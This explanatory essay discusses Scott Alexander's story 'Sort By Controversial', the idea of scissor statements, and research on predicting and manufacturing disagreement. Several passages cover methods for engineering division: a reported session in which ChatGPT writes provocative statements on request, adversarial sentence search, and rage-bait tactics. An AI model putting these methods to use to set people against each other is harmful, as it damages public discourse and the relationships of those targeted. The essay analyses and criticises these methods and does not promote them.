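# "Sort By Controversial": Scott Alexander's scissor statements and AI-optimized division

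## The story and what it means by a scissor statement

"Sort By Controversial" is a short story that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 October 2018. In it, a computer program learns from arguments on the discussion site Reddit and writes sentences that turn people into enemies. Alexander called these sentences scissor statements, and readers have since applied the phrase to real controversies.

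Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2013 he started Slate Star Codex, a blog about medicine, science, philosophy and politics, and in 2021 he moved to a new blog, Astral Codex Ten. Slate Star Codex was a main venue of the rationalist community, a largely online subculture whose members try to reason more carefully about evidence and belief.

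### The plot

The narrator is a programmer at a company that trains a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict text on Reddit. Users of the site vote posts and comments up or down, and one sorting option, "controversial," puts the most disputed items at the top. The company decides to train its network to predict controversy too because "Controversy sells," as the narrator explains in the passage that accompanies Matt Arnold's authorized audio reading (Alexander, 2021). A fairly new employee, an Indian woman who goes by Shiri, is given the job but can't get the program to work, so Brad, the boss, sends the narrator to help.

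Shiri has already tested the network on an archive of 1.7 billion Reddit comments, and it produced hypothetical scenarios about US politics that sounded controversial but did no harm. The company then tries the program on itself. The narrator later compares this to the Japanese army's bioweapon tests on Chinese prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study on African Americans, except that his firm, being "either nicer or dumber", tested Shiri's Scissor on its own staff.

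This time the output concerns programming. In the scene, which the weblog Boing Boing reprinted, the narrator thinks the program is printing obviously false statements, and Shiri insists that it isn't. He assumes her English is the problem and explains what "true" and "false" mean. She looks offended. The disputed statement endorses a way of building the company's code that he thinks combines every bad design technique into something nobody could ever fix. Shiri thinks it is the right plan and more or less what the company is already doing. She thinks moving away from it would take a total rewrite and make the code much worse.

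By now the narrator doubts his own sanity, so he goes next door to two senior coders, Blake and David. Blake wants to know why anyone is bothering him with such garbage. David, a native English speaker, agrees with Shiri. All four start fighting. The narrator remains certain that David has misunderstood the question. David feels increasingly patronized and tells the other two that they are crappy programmers who can't make basic architecture decisions. They take the matter to Brad. Alexander withholds the wording of the statement, so the reader cannot take a side.

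The quarrel leads to a firing and gets worse from there. In a 2019 thread on the community weblog MetaFilter, also titled *Sort By Controversial*, one reader described the escalation as going from a difference of opinion to violent disagreement and then to attempts to destroy the person who disagrees. The narrator later finds that items on the program's list match public controversies, including those over Colin Kaepernick and Brett Kavanaugh. Kaepernick is the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest racial injustice. Kavanaugh was accused, after his nomination to the US Supreme Court, of committing sexual assault as a teenager, and the Senate confirmed him less than a month before the story appeared. The narrator concludes that somebody is releasing scissor statements on purpose, and he ends up in the woods with a gun.

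His inference is weaker than he thinks. As the MetaFilter reader eviemath objected, a program trained on past controversies will naturally produce things that resemble them. Another reader thought that only the Kavanaugh affair and the company's own quarrel lay outside the Reddit archive, and that predicting the Kavanaugh affair took little foresight, since Reddit users had long been fighting over both sexual assault allegations and Republican court nominees. That reader also believed that machine learning can only remix what it has seen, which now looks wrong, but the point about Kavanaugh doesn't depend on that belief.

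### What makes a statement a scissor

A scissor statement seems unremarkable when read on a list, because the reader finds it trivially true or trivially false. When the narrator first sees one, he thinks the software is broken, and Blake is only annoyed at the interruption.

A scissor statement causes trouble when someone discusses it with a person who finds the opposite just as obvious. This makes it an odd weapon, since a person alone with it is safe. The narrator could have filed a bug report and gone home. Instead, he corrects Shiri, she stands her ground, and they fight. He then makes matters worse by fetching two more people to settle the argument.

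Once the disagreement is in the open, neither side can believe that the other means it. In an ordinary argument about software, a programmer can usually see why a colleague might prefer a different design, but the narrator can't. He wonders whether Shiri's English is poor, then whether she has misheard, then whether he is going mad. When David takes her side, the narrator goes back to assuming a misunderstanding, although David's English is perfect. It hardly occurs to him that two competent colleagues have understood the sentence and think it correct. They even disagree about how the company's existing code works, which they could check, but nobody in the scene opens the files.

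The quarrel then shifts from the claim to the people who hold it. David's complaint about the other two is already about what sort of programmers they are. Late in the story, in the passage that opens the *Sort By Controversial* thread, the narrator turns on anyone who thinks a firm rule against fighting over scissor statements would be enough. He tells them they haven't yet heard a really bad one, and asks how they can know there isn't some issue on which they would rather "just nuke the world" than go on sharing it with the people on the other side. He understands the mechanism better than anyone else in the story, but that hasn't helped him.

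Later definitions are looser. Salamon's *Scissors Statements*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines the term as "a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreements", which it does because many people disagree sharply about it and care a lot. As in the story, someone or something has searched for the sentence, but the disagreement no longer has to be surprising. A blunt slogan about abortion could meet Salamon's definition, though few adults would be astonished to learn that other people reject it. In the story's programming scene, that astonishment is most of what happens. The definition doesn't require a machine either, and people have tried to write such statements by hand, as in *real life sort by controversial*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

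Readers on MetaFilter disagreed about how much the original idea commits Alexander to. LizardBreath thought it had two premises, that people are strongly committed to their view of a scissor statement, and that which view they take is arbitrary, with no meaningful connection to what they know or to their general moral outlook. On this reading, the programming scene serves as an argument that if able colleagues can split at random over something that feels certain to each of them, perhaps the public split the same way over Kavanaugh. LizardBreath thought the second premise idiotic and noted that its only support is an episode Alexander made up. Another reader, "value of information", denied that the story implied any such thing.

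The scene gives some support to LizardBreath's reading. Shiri is new to the company and speaks English as a second language, while David is senior and a native speaker, yet they take the same side, so the split follows no line that the narrator can see. But Kaepernick and Kavanaugh divided Americans along obvious lines. The reader vogon_poet argued that a true scissor statement would have to cut across existing ideologies. It would be a political version of "the dress", the 2015 photograph of a garment that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Vogon_poet couldn't imagine what such a statement would be. Another critic, runcibleshaw, thought Alexander had cause and effect backwards, since Americans already disagreed about race and Kaepernick gave them a convenient symbol for that disagreement. That would make Kaepernick's protest closer to a wedge issue, an existing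 political question that somebody raises because it divides a population or a party.

mhum also objected that in 1863 the sentence "black people should be enslaved" would have counted as a scissor statement under the story's framework. It seemed obviously right to some Americans and monstrous to others, and they were at war. If that sentence qualifies, the term describes how people react to a statement, not whether one side is right. Readers who conclude that both sides of such an argument must be deluded are adding a claim the story doesn't make.

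### The controversial sort

Reddit's option is real, and the company once published the code for it. With *ups* for the number of votes in favour and *downs* for the number against, the formula is

score = (ups + downs)^b

where *b* is the smaller of the two vote counts divided by the larger. An item with no votes at all on one side scores zero. Reddit no longer publishes its code, so the site may rank things differently today.

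The score depends mostly on the exponent, *b*. A comment with 100 votes up and 100 down has *b* = 1 and scores 200, its total number of votes. One with 1,000 up and 100 down has more than five times as many votes, but its *b* is 0.1, so it scores only about 2 (1,100 raised to the power 0.1). Even a comment with five votes each way scores higher, at 10. The number of votes still matters when the split is close to even. A comment with 1,000 up and 800 down has *b* = 0.8 and scores about 402, roughly the same as one with 200 votes each way.

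A statistician on MetaFilter, eirias, was charmed by this set-up and compared it to modelling the variance instead of the mean. The comparison is a good one because the company in the story wants text that divides its audience rather than text that pleases it, and the variance measures that division. Count each upvote as +1 and each downvote as −1, and let *p* be the share of upvotes. The mean vote is then 2*p* − 1 and the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*). For the evenly split comment, the mean is zero, which by itself might suggest that nobody cared either way, but the variance is 1, its maximum. For the comment with 1,000 upvotes and 100 downvotes, the variance is about 0.33.

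Neither the variance nor Reddit's score measures how strongly people feel. A vote from someone who barely cares counts as much as one from someone who would cut off a relative over the issue. Suppose somebody posts the claim that blue is a nicer colour than green, and 5,000 people vote each way. The post scores 10,000. A post about abortion with 3,000 votes up and 1,000 down has *b* = 1/3 and scores about 16. The colour post ranks far higher, even though nobody has fallen out over it. Votes are also a rough guide to belief, because users vote a comment down for being rude or off topic as well as for being wrong.

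A network trained on this score would learn to write statements that split a large crowd evenly. To produce a scissor statement, it would also have to find the few of these that people feel certain about and can't forgive each other for disagreeing on. Alexander's fictional program does this without any help from the score. A real engineer would need another training signal, such as what people wrote to each other after voting.

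### Earlier versions of the idea

Alexander had already written about divisive material in his 2014 essay "The Toxoplasma of Rage", where he asked why the most disputed cases get the most attention. He argued that disagreement itself helps an idea to spread, partly because of signalling. Anyone can support a cause when the case for it is overwhelming, so doing so reveals little about a person's loyalty, whereas defending a doubtful case shows commitment. He used this to explain why PETA, an animal rights group that runs offensive campaigns, is far better known than the milder Vegan Outreach. He also cited "A Rape on Campus", a *Rolling Stone* article that the magazine later retracted.

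"The Toxoplasma of Rage" and the story share a subject but give different causes for the division. In the essay, nobody designs the quarrel. Activists, their opponents and the press each pass on what suits them, and the most divisive cases spread furthest. The essay's signalling account also requires the case to be doubtful, and people to have at least some sense that it is. In the story, a program is used to find the divisive sentence, and everyone who reads it feels certain about it. Several of the more sympathetic readers on MetaFilter defended something closer to the essay. One, ducky l'orange, didn't love the story but thought that online content was undergoing a kind of natural selection in favour of the divisive. Another, wildblueyonder, argued that some ways of framing a discussion make people take sides as tribes, that some of those also draw a lot of engagement, and that there are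 systems, and perhaps people, with an incentive to find and amplify them. This argument doesn't depend on scissor statements in the strict sense, and wildblueyonder was happy to call them wedge issues instead.

The other ancestor is a line of fiction about information that harms whoever takes it in. The British writer David Langford imagined images that crash the brain of anyone who sees them. He called them basilisks, after the monster whose look kills, and used them in his story "BLIT" (1988) and in "comp.basilisk FAQ" (1999), which takes the form of an internet help page. One MetaFilter reader saw "Sort By Controversial" as the same idea with words instead of images. Boing Boing grouped it with the novels *Lexicon* and *Snow Crash*, in which language works like a spell. Another reader thought Alexander had taken the idea from Project Itoh's novel *Genocidal Organ*, in which certain patterns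 of speech trigger mass killing.

Langford's basilisk harms each viewer individually, whatever anyone else thinks of the picture, and a blindfold is a complete defence. A scissor statement instead leaves its reader's mind intact and ruins their relations with other people. The reader doesn't feel harmed, or at least not by the statement, because they think the whole problem is that the others are fools or villains.

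### The dispute over the narrator

Much of the MetaFilter thread was about Shiri, the narrator's Indian colleague. When she disagrees with him about software, he decides that she doesn't know what "true" means. One commenter, mhum, wondered whether Alexander had ever met an Indian software developer, particularly one who had managed to qualify for a US work visa. Another, reductiondesign, called the writing "bizarrely racist" even if Alexander meant it as a clever comment on controversy.

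Others attributed the prejudice to the narrator. Wildblueyonder read him as someone only just becoming aware of his own limits, possibly racist and unwilling to examine the firing in that light. On this reading, his conclusions deserve no more trust than those of the broken men who narrate H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Runcibleshaw, judging by Alexander's other writing, doubted that he was sophisticated enough to create such a narrator. The commenter kewb, whose comment drew more approval than most, accepted that the ambiguity was deliberate but disliked it as a gimmick that provokes some readers so that others can feel dispassionate.

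The scene supports reading the narrator as unreliable. Alexander has David, whose English is faultless, repeat Shiri's opinion almost point for point, so the narrator's explanation for her behaviour no longer works. The narrator doesn't notice this and still believes that both of them have misunderstood. He records that David feels condescended to, and says that Blake, who agrees with the narrator, "gave the reasonable response". An author who shared the narrator's view of Shiri would have had no reason to include David. This reading doesn't answer kewb's complaint about the use of a racial insult as bait, and it leaves Shiri with little to do in the scene except be wrong in the narrator's eyes.

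A commenter named medusa wrote that the story's slide from disagreement to personal destruction was a remarkably good outline of what had happened after medusa began pointing out sexism and racism at work. That quarrel had a cause, but someone who viewed it the way the story's narrator does would have seen only a colleague who had inexplicably stopped making sense.

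## How the term spread and what it was applied to

The term reached *The New York Times* on 22 January 2019, twelve weeks after the story appeared, when the columnist Ross Douthat published "The Covington Scissor", about a video from Washington that Americans had spent the weekend fighting over. The column brought the idea to people who had little reason to read a rationalist blog. Douthat had a devoted following among conservative Christians. When he left the paper, *The Douthat Decade*, an essay in the religious magazine First Things, compared their grief to what fans would feel if Taylor Swift gave up songwriting.

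### The Covington video

On 18 January 2019, boys from Covington Catholic High School in Kentucky were waiting for their buses at the Lincoln Memorial after the March for Life, an anti-abortion rally. Some wore red hats with Donald Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again". Five Black Hebrew Israelites, members of a religious movement, shouted insults at passers-by and then at the boys, who answered with school sports chants. Nathan Phillips, a Native American activist who had come for the Indigenous Peoples March, walked up to the boys beating a drum and singing. One student, Nick Sandmann, stood facing him with an expression that could be read as a smile or a smirk.

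The first clips lasted about a minute and showed little except Phillips drumming with the boys around him. A Twitter account reposted one with a caption about a "MAGA loser gleefully bothering a Native American protester", and it had more than 2.5 million views by 21 January. The Christian Science Monitor's *Covington clash* (2019) reported that the diocese apologized. The diocese and the school also said they might expel students. Then longer recordings appeared that included the earlier insults. Phillips confirmed that he had approached the boys and said he had wanted to calm things down. Sandmann said he had smiled to show he wouldn't be provoked. Some people now thought the boys had done nothing wrong, while others still saw them disrespecting a Native elder. Students' families reported death threats, and the school closed for a day. A week after the encounter, the bishop apologized to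 Sandmann for condemning the boys too early.

Douthat thought all this fitted the story. He defined a scissor as "a statement, an idea, or a scenario" that provokes "total incredulity that somebody could possibly disagree", followed by mounting fury until each side feels it must win or perish. Bonnie Kristian later quoted his definition in The Week's *3 ways social media pulls us into dumb and dangerous debates*. Sykes (2019), in *Four Lessons From the Covington Kids Kerfuffle*, called the column "absurdly brilliant" and added the story's account of how such a fight grows. Each side first thinks its opponents are imbeciles, then notices small lies in their defence, decides that the lies are connected, and ends up convinced that its opponents have to make everybody hate it. Sykes listed Covington alongside Kaepernick, Kavanaugh, campus rape and wedding cakes for gay couples.

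The incredulity was certainly there. Sappenfield (2019), in *Two things we know about the Covington viral video*, thought that what people saw in the footage probably depended on who they were. But the programmers in Alexander's story all read the same sentence and split at once, whereas many people judged the boys from a one-minute clip and others from much longer recordings. Some of the disagreement was therefore ordinary disagreement between people with different evidence. Opinion was also less split at first than the label suggests. The boys' own diocese condemned them, and Sykes, who ended up critical of both sides, admitted tweeting "WTF is wrong with people" after the first videos.

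People also changed their minds, unlike anyone in the story's programming scene. The bishop did so within a week, and Sykes came to think the boys had acted well at times and poorly at others. Douthat's term best fits the disagreement that remained after the longer recordings became public, when people with access to the same footage still couldn't believe each other.

### From an event to a nickname and a tactic

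In the story, a program writes the divisive sentences. Douthat's definition had already extended the term by including a "scenario", which could be an event nobody composed, such as the meeting at the Lincoln Memorial. In August 2020 Helen Lewis applied the term to a single word in an *Atlantic* essay called "The Mythology of Karen". "Karen", a joke that spread by itself, is a mocking name for a white woman who acts as if she were entitled to special treatment. Its defenders think it describes a real form of racism, while its critics hear an insult that can silence any woman who complains.

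Kristian's article of August 2021 focused more on how a scissor works. In her account, it suspends people's "theory of mind", the ability to understand that others reach different conclusions because they have different experiences, wants and principles. She compared online quarrels to a rip current, which a scissor topic sets going. A "take trap" pulls people in. She borrowed that term from the writer Samuel D. James for the feeling that one must post about an issue whether or not one knows or cares much about it. This pressure to join in on social media fills a gap in the story, whose narrator starts arguing only because he thinks he has found a bug.

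Kristian's one criticism was that the idea may set too high a bar. She pointed out that people write posts beginning "Imagine thinking ..." even about matters such as the size of the welfare state, where they ought to be able to see why others disagree. The historian Paul Matzko had observed that people who use the phrase present the other view as too outlandish to imagine. But someone who writes it may understand the other side and be showing off for friends. Readers can't easily tell real bafflement from pretense, so such posts are a poor guide to whether a topic is a scissor.

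By the summer of 2023, the scissor statement had become a deliberate tactic. The writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell included it in a list of ten rage-baiting techniques, or ways to provoke people into responding, that he compiled for Gizmodo's *‘Flaming Strawmen’?* The article opened with Erica Marsh, a left-wing influencer whose outrageous opinions had made her a favourite target of conservatives. She apparently didn't exist. Her photos looked doctored, and Twitter suspended the account after *The Washington Post* asked about it.

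Gizmodo's entry, *Scissor Statements*, describes an idea that one audience finds ridiculous and another finds plausible or at least worth considering. This is a much weaker requirement than Alexander's. The example is a proposal to fight systemic oppression with a progressive tax on personal attractiveness. Hardly anyone will find the tax obviously right, but the post succeeds if enough people are angry that somebody might. Marsh's posts worked in a similar way, by making one side furious with an opponent who was probably invented.

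### Two candidates, two blind spots

The LessWrong post *Scissors Statements for President?*, written around the US presidential election of November 2024, applied the term to people. A moderator kept it off the site's front page because it was election day. The poster was confused about why Americans "keep getting scissors statements" as candidates and offered a simple model of how such a candidate divides voters.

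Suppose that people who are good at seeing one problem tend to be bad at seeing another, and that each of two candidates would be a disaster on a different one of these problems. Each candidate then looks acceptable to anyone who can't see the problem on which that candidate would be a disaster. One commenter's example of how political opponents talk past each other fits this pattern, with environmental damage and job losses as the two problems. One candidate's supporters think their economic policy will hardly affect the environment, and the other's supporters think their environmental policy will hardly affect the economy.

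The post's scenario requires the two abilities to be anti-correlated because this increases the share of voters who see exactly one problem. If half of voters can see A, half can see B, and the abilities are unrelated, a quarter of voters see both problems and dislike both candidates, a quarter see neither and could live with either, and only half see exactly one. If the abilities are perfectly anti-correlated, every voter sees exactly one problem, so each has one acceptable candidate and one who looks like a catastrophe, and the electorate divides evenly.

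Susan, who supports Y, can see A but not B. When the voters talk, she questions X's keenest supporters and correctly finds that they don't understand A. She wrongly concludes that this explains their vote and that they have nothing to teach her, when in fact they can see B. Robert, who supports X, makes the same mistake in reverse. Each has checked the facts and found real ignorance, so each feels that the matter is closed. After that, both find it harder to learn anything, because people come to treat noticing A as a sign of belonging to the group that denies B. The poster thinks language then helps to reinforce this, with one short word that means both that A matters and that B is fake.

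This model explains political incredulity better than the programming scene does. Critics on MetaFilter complained that the story made people's opinions arbitrary, but in the model Susan and Robert both have good reasons, and each is right about something. The model also explains why they are astonished. Susan can't see what is wrong with Y, so a vote against Y looks to her like only a vote for a disaster. The model assumes that the two blind spots are about equally serious. If B were trivial, Susan would be making a much smaller mistake, but she couldn't use the model to find that out.

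The poster hoped that understanding the trick would help undo it. Susan might try supposing that Robert is voting against Y more than for X, and ask what worries him about Y. Commenters doubted that she would. One thought she would find it hard to accept that she and almost everyone she talks to have a blind spot. Another suspected that people can't easily see things as an opponent does without taking on some of the opponent's values, and that Susan may fear that sympathy will help Robert's side. That commenter also pointed out that Susan's own allies might punish her for trying. The poster replied that Susan could study how the illusion fools both of them without entertaining the idea that X is a good candidate.

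The model explains how a divisive candidate affects voters, but the poster had no guess about why elections produce such candidates. One commenter blamed the voting system. Under first past the post, where each voter chooses one candidate and the largest total wins, running a divisive candidate can be the winning strategy, and the commenter expected even ranked-choice voting to do better. Voting theorists call one version of the problem a center squeeze. Suppose 40 per cent of voters put the left candidate first, 35 per cent the right candidate and 25 per cent the centrist, and that voters on each wing prefer the centrist to the opposite wing. The centrist would beat the left candidate 60 to 40 and the right candidate 65 to 35, but loses when all three run. Ranked-choice voting doesn't help in this example, because it first eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, who is the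 centrist.

Another commenter blamed the parties, arguing that they move towards the centre to win and then keep their more extreme supporters interested by searching for the most divisive things they can say about the opponent. The poster asked why that should succeed when the opposing party is working just as hard to prevent it. The commenter answered that attack is easier than defence, since everyone has something wrong with them, and that persuading even a fifth of voters would be enough for a landslide if the other side didn't do the same. In this explanation, campaign staff deliberately search for divisive statements, as the program does in Alexander's story.

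These explanations are compatible with the blind spots, because they concern how candidates are chosen, while the model concerns how voters see them afterwards. But they suggest different remedies. If the voting system is to blame, the next election would still offer two candidates like X and Y even if Susan came to understand Robert completely. All of these arguments rest on simple models, without polling or comparisons between countries with different voting systems.

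### Uses in discussions of AI

On forums about AI risk, people have used the story informally, as shorthand and as a prompt for experiments. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, hosts Salamon's short definition of the term, which makes no argument about AI. The post *real life sort by controversial* tries out the story's idea. The poster checked that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, knew the plot, asked it for scissor statements, and published the conversation with a selection of the best ones. One person chose these by reading the transcript, which falls far short of showing that they could set colleagues against each other, as the statements in the story do.

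In a MetaFilter thread on *Sort By Controversial*, the reader wildblueyonder wondered why the narrator, who knows how to rebuild the program, doesn't try to build its opposite to generate statements that make peace. Another reader, Gryftir, asked whether whoever releases the statements in the story might be trying to inoculate the public against them.

### Flashpoints and their causes

The controversies that the press called scissors all had a history. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, described the Covington video as a political and cultural Rorschach test, but added that people's reactions were part of fierce national debates over privilege, race and identity. Those debates were much older than the video. Runcibleshaw's objection about Kaepernick in *Sort By Controversial* also applies here. That reader called headlines of this kind "flashpoints for an underlying division that already exists".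 Kewb thought the explanation lay in "whole histories" and that it was a mistake to look for a special property in the statements. Another reader, running order squabble fest, noted that people's feelings about Kaepernick and Kavanaugh are tied to their own lives, sometimes to past trauma, and that their reactions are perfectly explicable, which would mean that no scissor statement is needed to explain them.

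Two weeks after Douthat's column, the reader ducky l'orange predicted that centrist pundits would use the idea to trivialize public outrage. The worry has some merit, because calling Covington a scissor makes it easy to stop asking what happened there. Some of the Indigenous marchers felt that a crowd of boys had mocked them. Sandmann thought news organizations had defamed him, and several later settled with him, although he lost his cases against others. Evidence can help assess these complaints because they concern particular acts. But people can use the label without ignoring that evidence. Sykes used the label and still reached a judgement about how the boys had behaved.

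Wildblueyonder's argument from incentives holds despite the objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone having invented a new division. Someone looking for flashpoints doesn't need to know why people clash there, since a program or a practised human could map public discussion and notice where fights break out. Rose-Stockwell's list of those who gain from rage bait includes political operatives, activists and "conflict entrepreneurs". He thinks ordinary users get drawn in as well, because when an angry post does well, its author starts to assume that the world wants anger. How far social media feeds reward hostility is an empirical question.

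The old conflict also doesn't explain why this encounter became a national quarrel. Americans were just as divided over race and Trump on 17 January 2019, the day before it happened, and plenty of unpleasant encounters between strangers never reach 2.5 million views. The cause may have been the caption, the hats, the boy's expression, the two marches on the same day or plain luck.

Calling a controversy a scissor doesn't show that its wording caused the division. People were already fighting about Covington when they gave it that label, and the same was true of everything else on Sykes's list. Suppose a thousand similar clips go online in a year and one of them causes an uproar. A writer who studies that clip will find features that seem made to divide people, such as a red hat or a smirk, but many of the other 999 may have had them too. We also don't know how people would have reacted to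 the same minute of film under a neutral caption. To show that wording matters, a researcher would have to choose the statements before anyone had fought over them, give different versions of the same claim to similar groups of people, and report the ones that provoked little reaction too.

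## Attempts to predict and manufacture disagreement

### A trial with ChatGPT

In *real life sort by controversial*, ChatGPT wrote the statements before anyone had argued about them, as a proper test requires. It first gave general advice on starting an argument online, then listed statements on ten familiar subjects, such as guns, abortion and vaccination, each with a sample tweet. Over the next few rounds, the poster asked for first-person stories, stronger emotion and clashes with friends or relatives, and later for a list aimed at LessWrong readers.

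The poster didn't think the results were the best possible scissor statements, or even the most triggering, but found it scary that a free chatbot had produced them after a few prompts. They then spent an hour trying to sharpen one statement and reported that it "didn't get much sharper".

Commenters were harsher. One argued that most of the provocation came from particular wordings, such as "recklessly endangering" and "intellectually lazy", and hardly any from the positions themselves. Another said the statements just gave one side of well-known controversies in somewhat obnoxious language. Someone who read the LessWrong list found it rather boring and already agreed with most of it. The transcript supports these criticisms. Over five versions, the vaccination tweet gained a boastful mother in a park, later changed to a close family friend, while the statement it illustrated, that refusing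 to vaccinate one's children is child abuse, stayed the same word for word.

The story's narrator mistook his first scissor statement for a software bug, but nobody would make that mistake with ChatGPT's tweets. One commenter suggested that claims about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, can seem trivially true to some people and trivially false to others, but conceded that the disagreement doesn't provoke extreme opposition.

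The poster didn't measure anyone's reactions, and the commenters knew they were supposed to be reading scissor statements. ChatGPT was working from a description of scissor statements it had learned in training, and the poster gave it no data on what divides people. Its plot summary didn't mention that a scissor statement seems obvious to each side, and the poster's first request was only for a tweet likely to cause continuing debate. The chatbot was probably running GPT-3.5, which is an old model, so the trial is weak evidence of what a current one could do.

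### Predicting controversy on Reddit

Alexander's program starts with vote data. Hessel and Lee (2019) tried to do the predictive part of its task in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, though their aim was to warn users and moderators. They collected posts from six Reddit communities: AskMen, AskWomen, Fitness, LifeProTips, personalfinance and relationships. In each, they kept posts with at least 30 comments, ranked them by share of upvotes, and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. They also dropped the few posts with more downvotes than upvotes.

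These labels agreed closely with Reddit's own controversial sort, but the posts labelled controversial were only mildly so. They averaged 66 to 72 per cent upvotes, depending on the community, compared with 90 to 93 per cent for the others. Hessel and Lee left out communities where their labels matched Reddit's ranking less well, including PoliticalDiscussion, which would have been the most relevant.

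Using only a post's text and the time it went up, Hessel and Lee's best classifier predicted whether the post would be controversial with accuracy ranging from 65.4 per cent in AskWomen to 69.3 per cent in relationships, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Knowing who had written the post didn't help, but adding early comments improved the predictions. In AskMen, the first 15 minutes of comments were enough for a significant improvement. Posts in a working feed would be harder to classify, because they include the middling ones that Hessel and Lee discarded.

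Classifiers trained on one community predicted controversy poorly in another. Using posts and their first hour of comments, a classifier trained and tested on AskMen was right 65.6 per cent of the time. One trained on AskWomen and tested on AskMen was right 55.8 per cent of the time, losing 63 per cent of the advantage over guessing. The shape and speed of the reply threads transferred better than the words did. For example, mentions of "my parents" were associated with controversy in personalfinance, where people ask about living at home, but with a lack of controversy in relationships. Someone building a real version of Shiri's program would therefore need data on the particular people they wanted to divide.

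BERT, the language model behind those figures, is now dated, and later researchers have changed the task as well as the tools. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) describes a model trained on Wikipedia topics, including controversial ones such as "Feminism" and uncontroversial ones such as "Snow leopard". On 250 hand-labelled Reddit posts, it reached an ROC-AUC of 0.90, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen controversial post above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one 90 per cent of the time. The figure isn't comparable with Hessel and Lee's accuracy, because these labels were based on what annotators thought looked controversial, while Hessel and Lee's were based on how users voted. Annotators could miss a scissor statement, which looks like a platitude to whoever reads it, and so could a model that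 agreed with them. *From Static Analysis to Audience Dissemination* (2026), which cites Hessel and Lee, instead uses several AI agents to detect controversy without special training.

Predicting that a group will split is also easier than predicting who will take which side. *SOLAR* (2025) attempts the harder task for individual users of a Reddit forum where people judge who is in the wrong in a personal dispute. It models how each user trades one value off against another. Its predictions beat those of rival methods but became clearly worse on the cases that matter for finding scissor statements, the controversial ones where the most popular verdict had less than 70 per cent support.

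### Sentences that split language models

Shiri's Scissor must also search for the divisive sentence. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for sentences that divided nine language models, rather than people, to learn which model came closest to human judgement. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so two models disagree about a pair of sentences when each assigns a higher probability to a different one.

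Golan and colleagues began with 231,725 eight-word sentences from Reddit. They kept the 85,749 that at least one model ranked in its upper half and another ranked in its lower half. They then chose 360 pairs, out of billions possible, on which two models strongly disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 rated the second sentence more likely. Another model, ELECTRA, rated the first more likely, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

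They also manufactured sentences. Starting from an ordinary sentence *n*, a program replaced one word at a time to produce a new sentence *s* that would

minimize log p(*s* | model A), subject to log p(*s* | model B) ≥ log p(*n* | model B).

The program made the sentence as unlikely as it could under model A without making it any less likely under model B. It turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is less likely than the original under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA.

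Someone could try the same method with two models that predict what two groups of people believe, and search for a sentence that one group would accept and the other reject. But when Golan and colleagues asked 100 people to compare original sentences with rewritten ones, the people systematically preferred the originals, even where the best models rated the rewritten version at least as likely, so the search had found the models' mistakes. A search for sentences that divide simulated Democrats from simulated Republicans could likewise return sentences that don't divide real Democrats from real Republicans.

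Sentence pairs that divided the models did not reliably divide people. At least nine out of ten participants chose the same sentence in 52 per cent of randomly matched pairs and in 60 per cent of pairs in which the program had rewritten both sentences. The figure fell to 37 per cent for contested pairs taken from Reddit unchanged, so those divided people somewhat more. But participants were judging which sentence they were more likely to come across, and disagreement about that rarely damages friendships. GPT-2, which matched people best overall, is also far weaker than current models, and a search for contested pairs would find fewer mistakes to exploit in a model that predicted people better.

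### Pictures that split viewers

Researchers have had more success with colour. Nobody designed the photograph of "the dress" to divide viewers, and researchers only later explained why people saw it differently. In *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) reasoned that if they understood the effect, they should be able to produce it on purpose.

They photographed pink and mint-green Crocs, a brand of plastic clog, against a black background, which gave viewers few clues about the lighting. They lit the shoes with coloured light chosen to make them reflect something close to grey. They put white socks beside the shoes, and the socks took on the colour of the light. A viewer who assumes that socks like these are white can infer that the light is, say, green, correct for it and see pink shoes. A viewer who thinks the socks are green has nothing to correct for and sees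 the shoes as grey or green.

The pictures worked on most of the 5,762 people whose answers the researchers analysed. Under ordinary light, about 98 per cent agreed on the colour of the shoes. Under green light, in the picture that divided viewers most evenly, 40 per cent saw the pink shoes as green, and more than 10 per cent chose each of pink, grey and beige. People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see the shoes as pink as those who didn't. Viewers were also consistent across pictures. Of those who saw pink shoes in this picture, 86 per cent also saw them as pink in one other picture, compared with 18 per cent of the whole sample.

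The effect is better supported than the explanation for it. Seeing the socks as white and the shoes as pink may both be part of one inference about the light, in which case the first doesn't explain the second. Whether people wore white tube socks is a more independent measure of experience, but it only weakly predicted what they saw, as Wallisch and Karlovich acknowledge. They still conclude that differing prior assumptions probably underlie polarized disagreement in thinking more generally, which a survey about shoes can't establish.

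Still, their method suggests that a scissor statement might work by removing the context that normally makes people agree and leaving a cue that they interpret according to their experience. The first Covington clips happened to fit that description, since they lacked context and Sandmann's expression was ambiguous. The shoes reproduce the astonishment in Alexander's programming scene fairly well, because each viewer simply sees a colour, but they don't reproduce the hatred. The survey never brought together viewers who disagreed, and they would have had little reason to fight if it had.

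### Why an average can miss a scissor

Wallisch and Karlovich could see the split because they counted how many people gave each answer. Large persuasion experiments usually report the average change in opinion among everyone who saw a message, and that average can hide a split completely.

Suppose 100 people rate their support for a policy on a 100-point scale, and all start at 50. After reading a message, half move up to 60 and half move down to 40. The average change is zero, so the message appears to have had no effect. But the gap between the two halves has grown from 0 to 20 points, and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, has risen from 0 to 10. A message that moved everyone up to 60 would have an average effect of 10 points and create no division.

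Real people don't all start at 50, so a researcher would compare the spread of opinion in a group that had read the statement with the spread in a similar group that had read something dull. This would reveal a split even if nobody could predict who would move which way. But people can move apart and still be unsure, so the researcher should also ask how certain they are and what share of other people they expect to agree with them. Readers of a true scissor statement would be nearly certain and would expect nearly everyone to agree.

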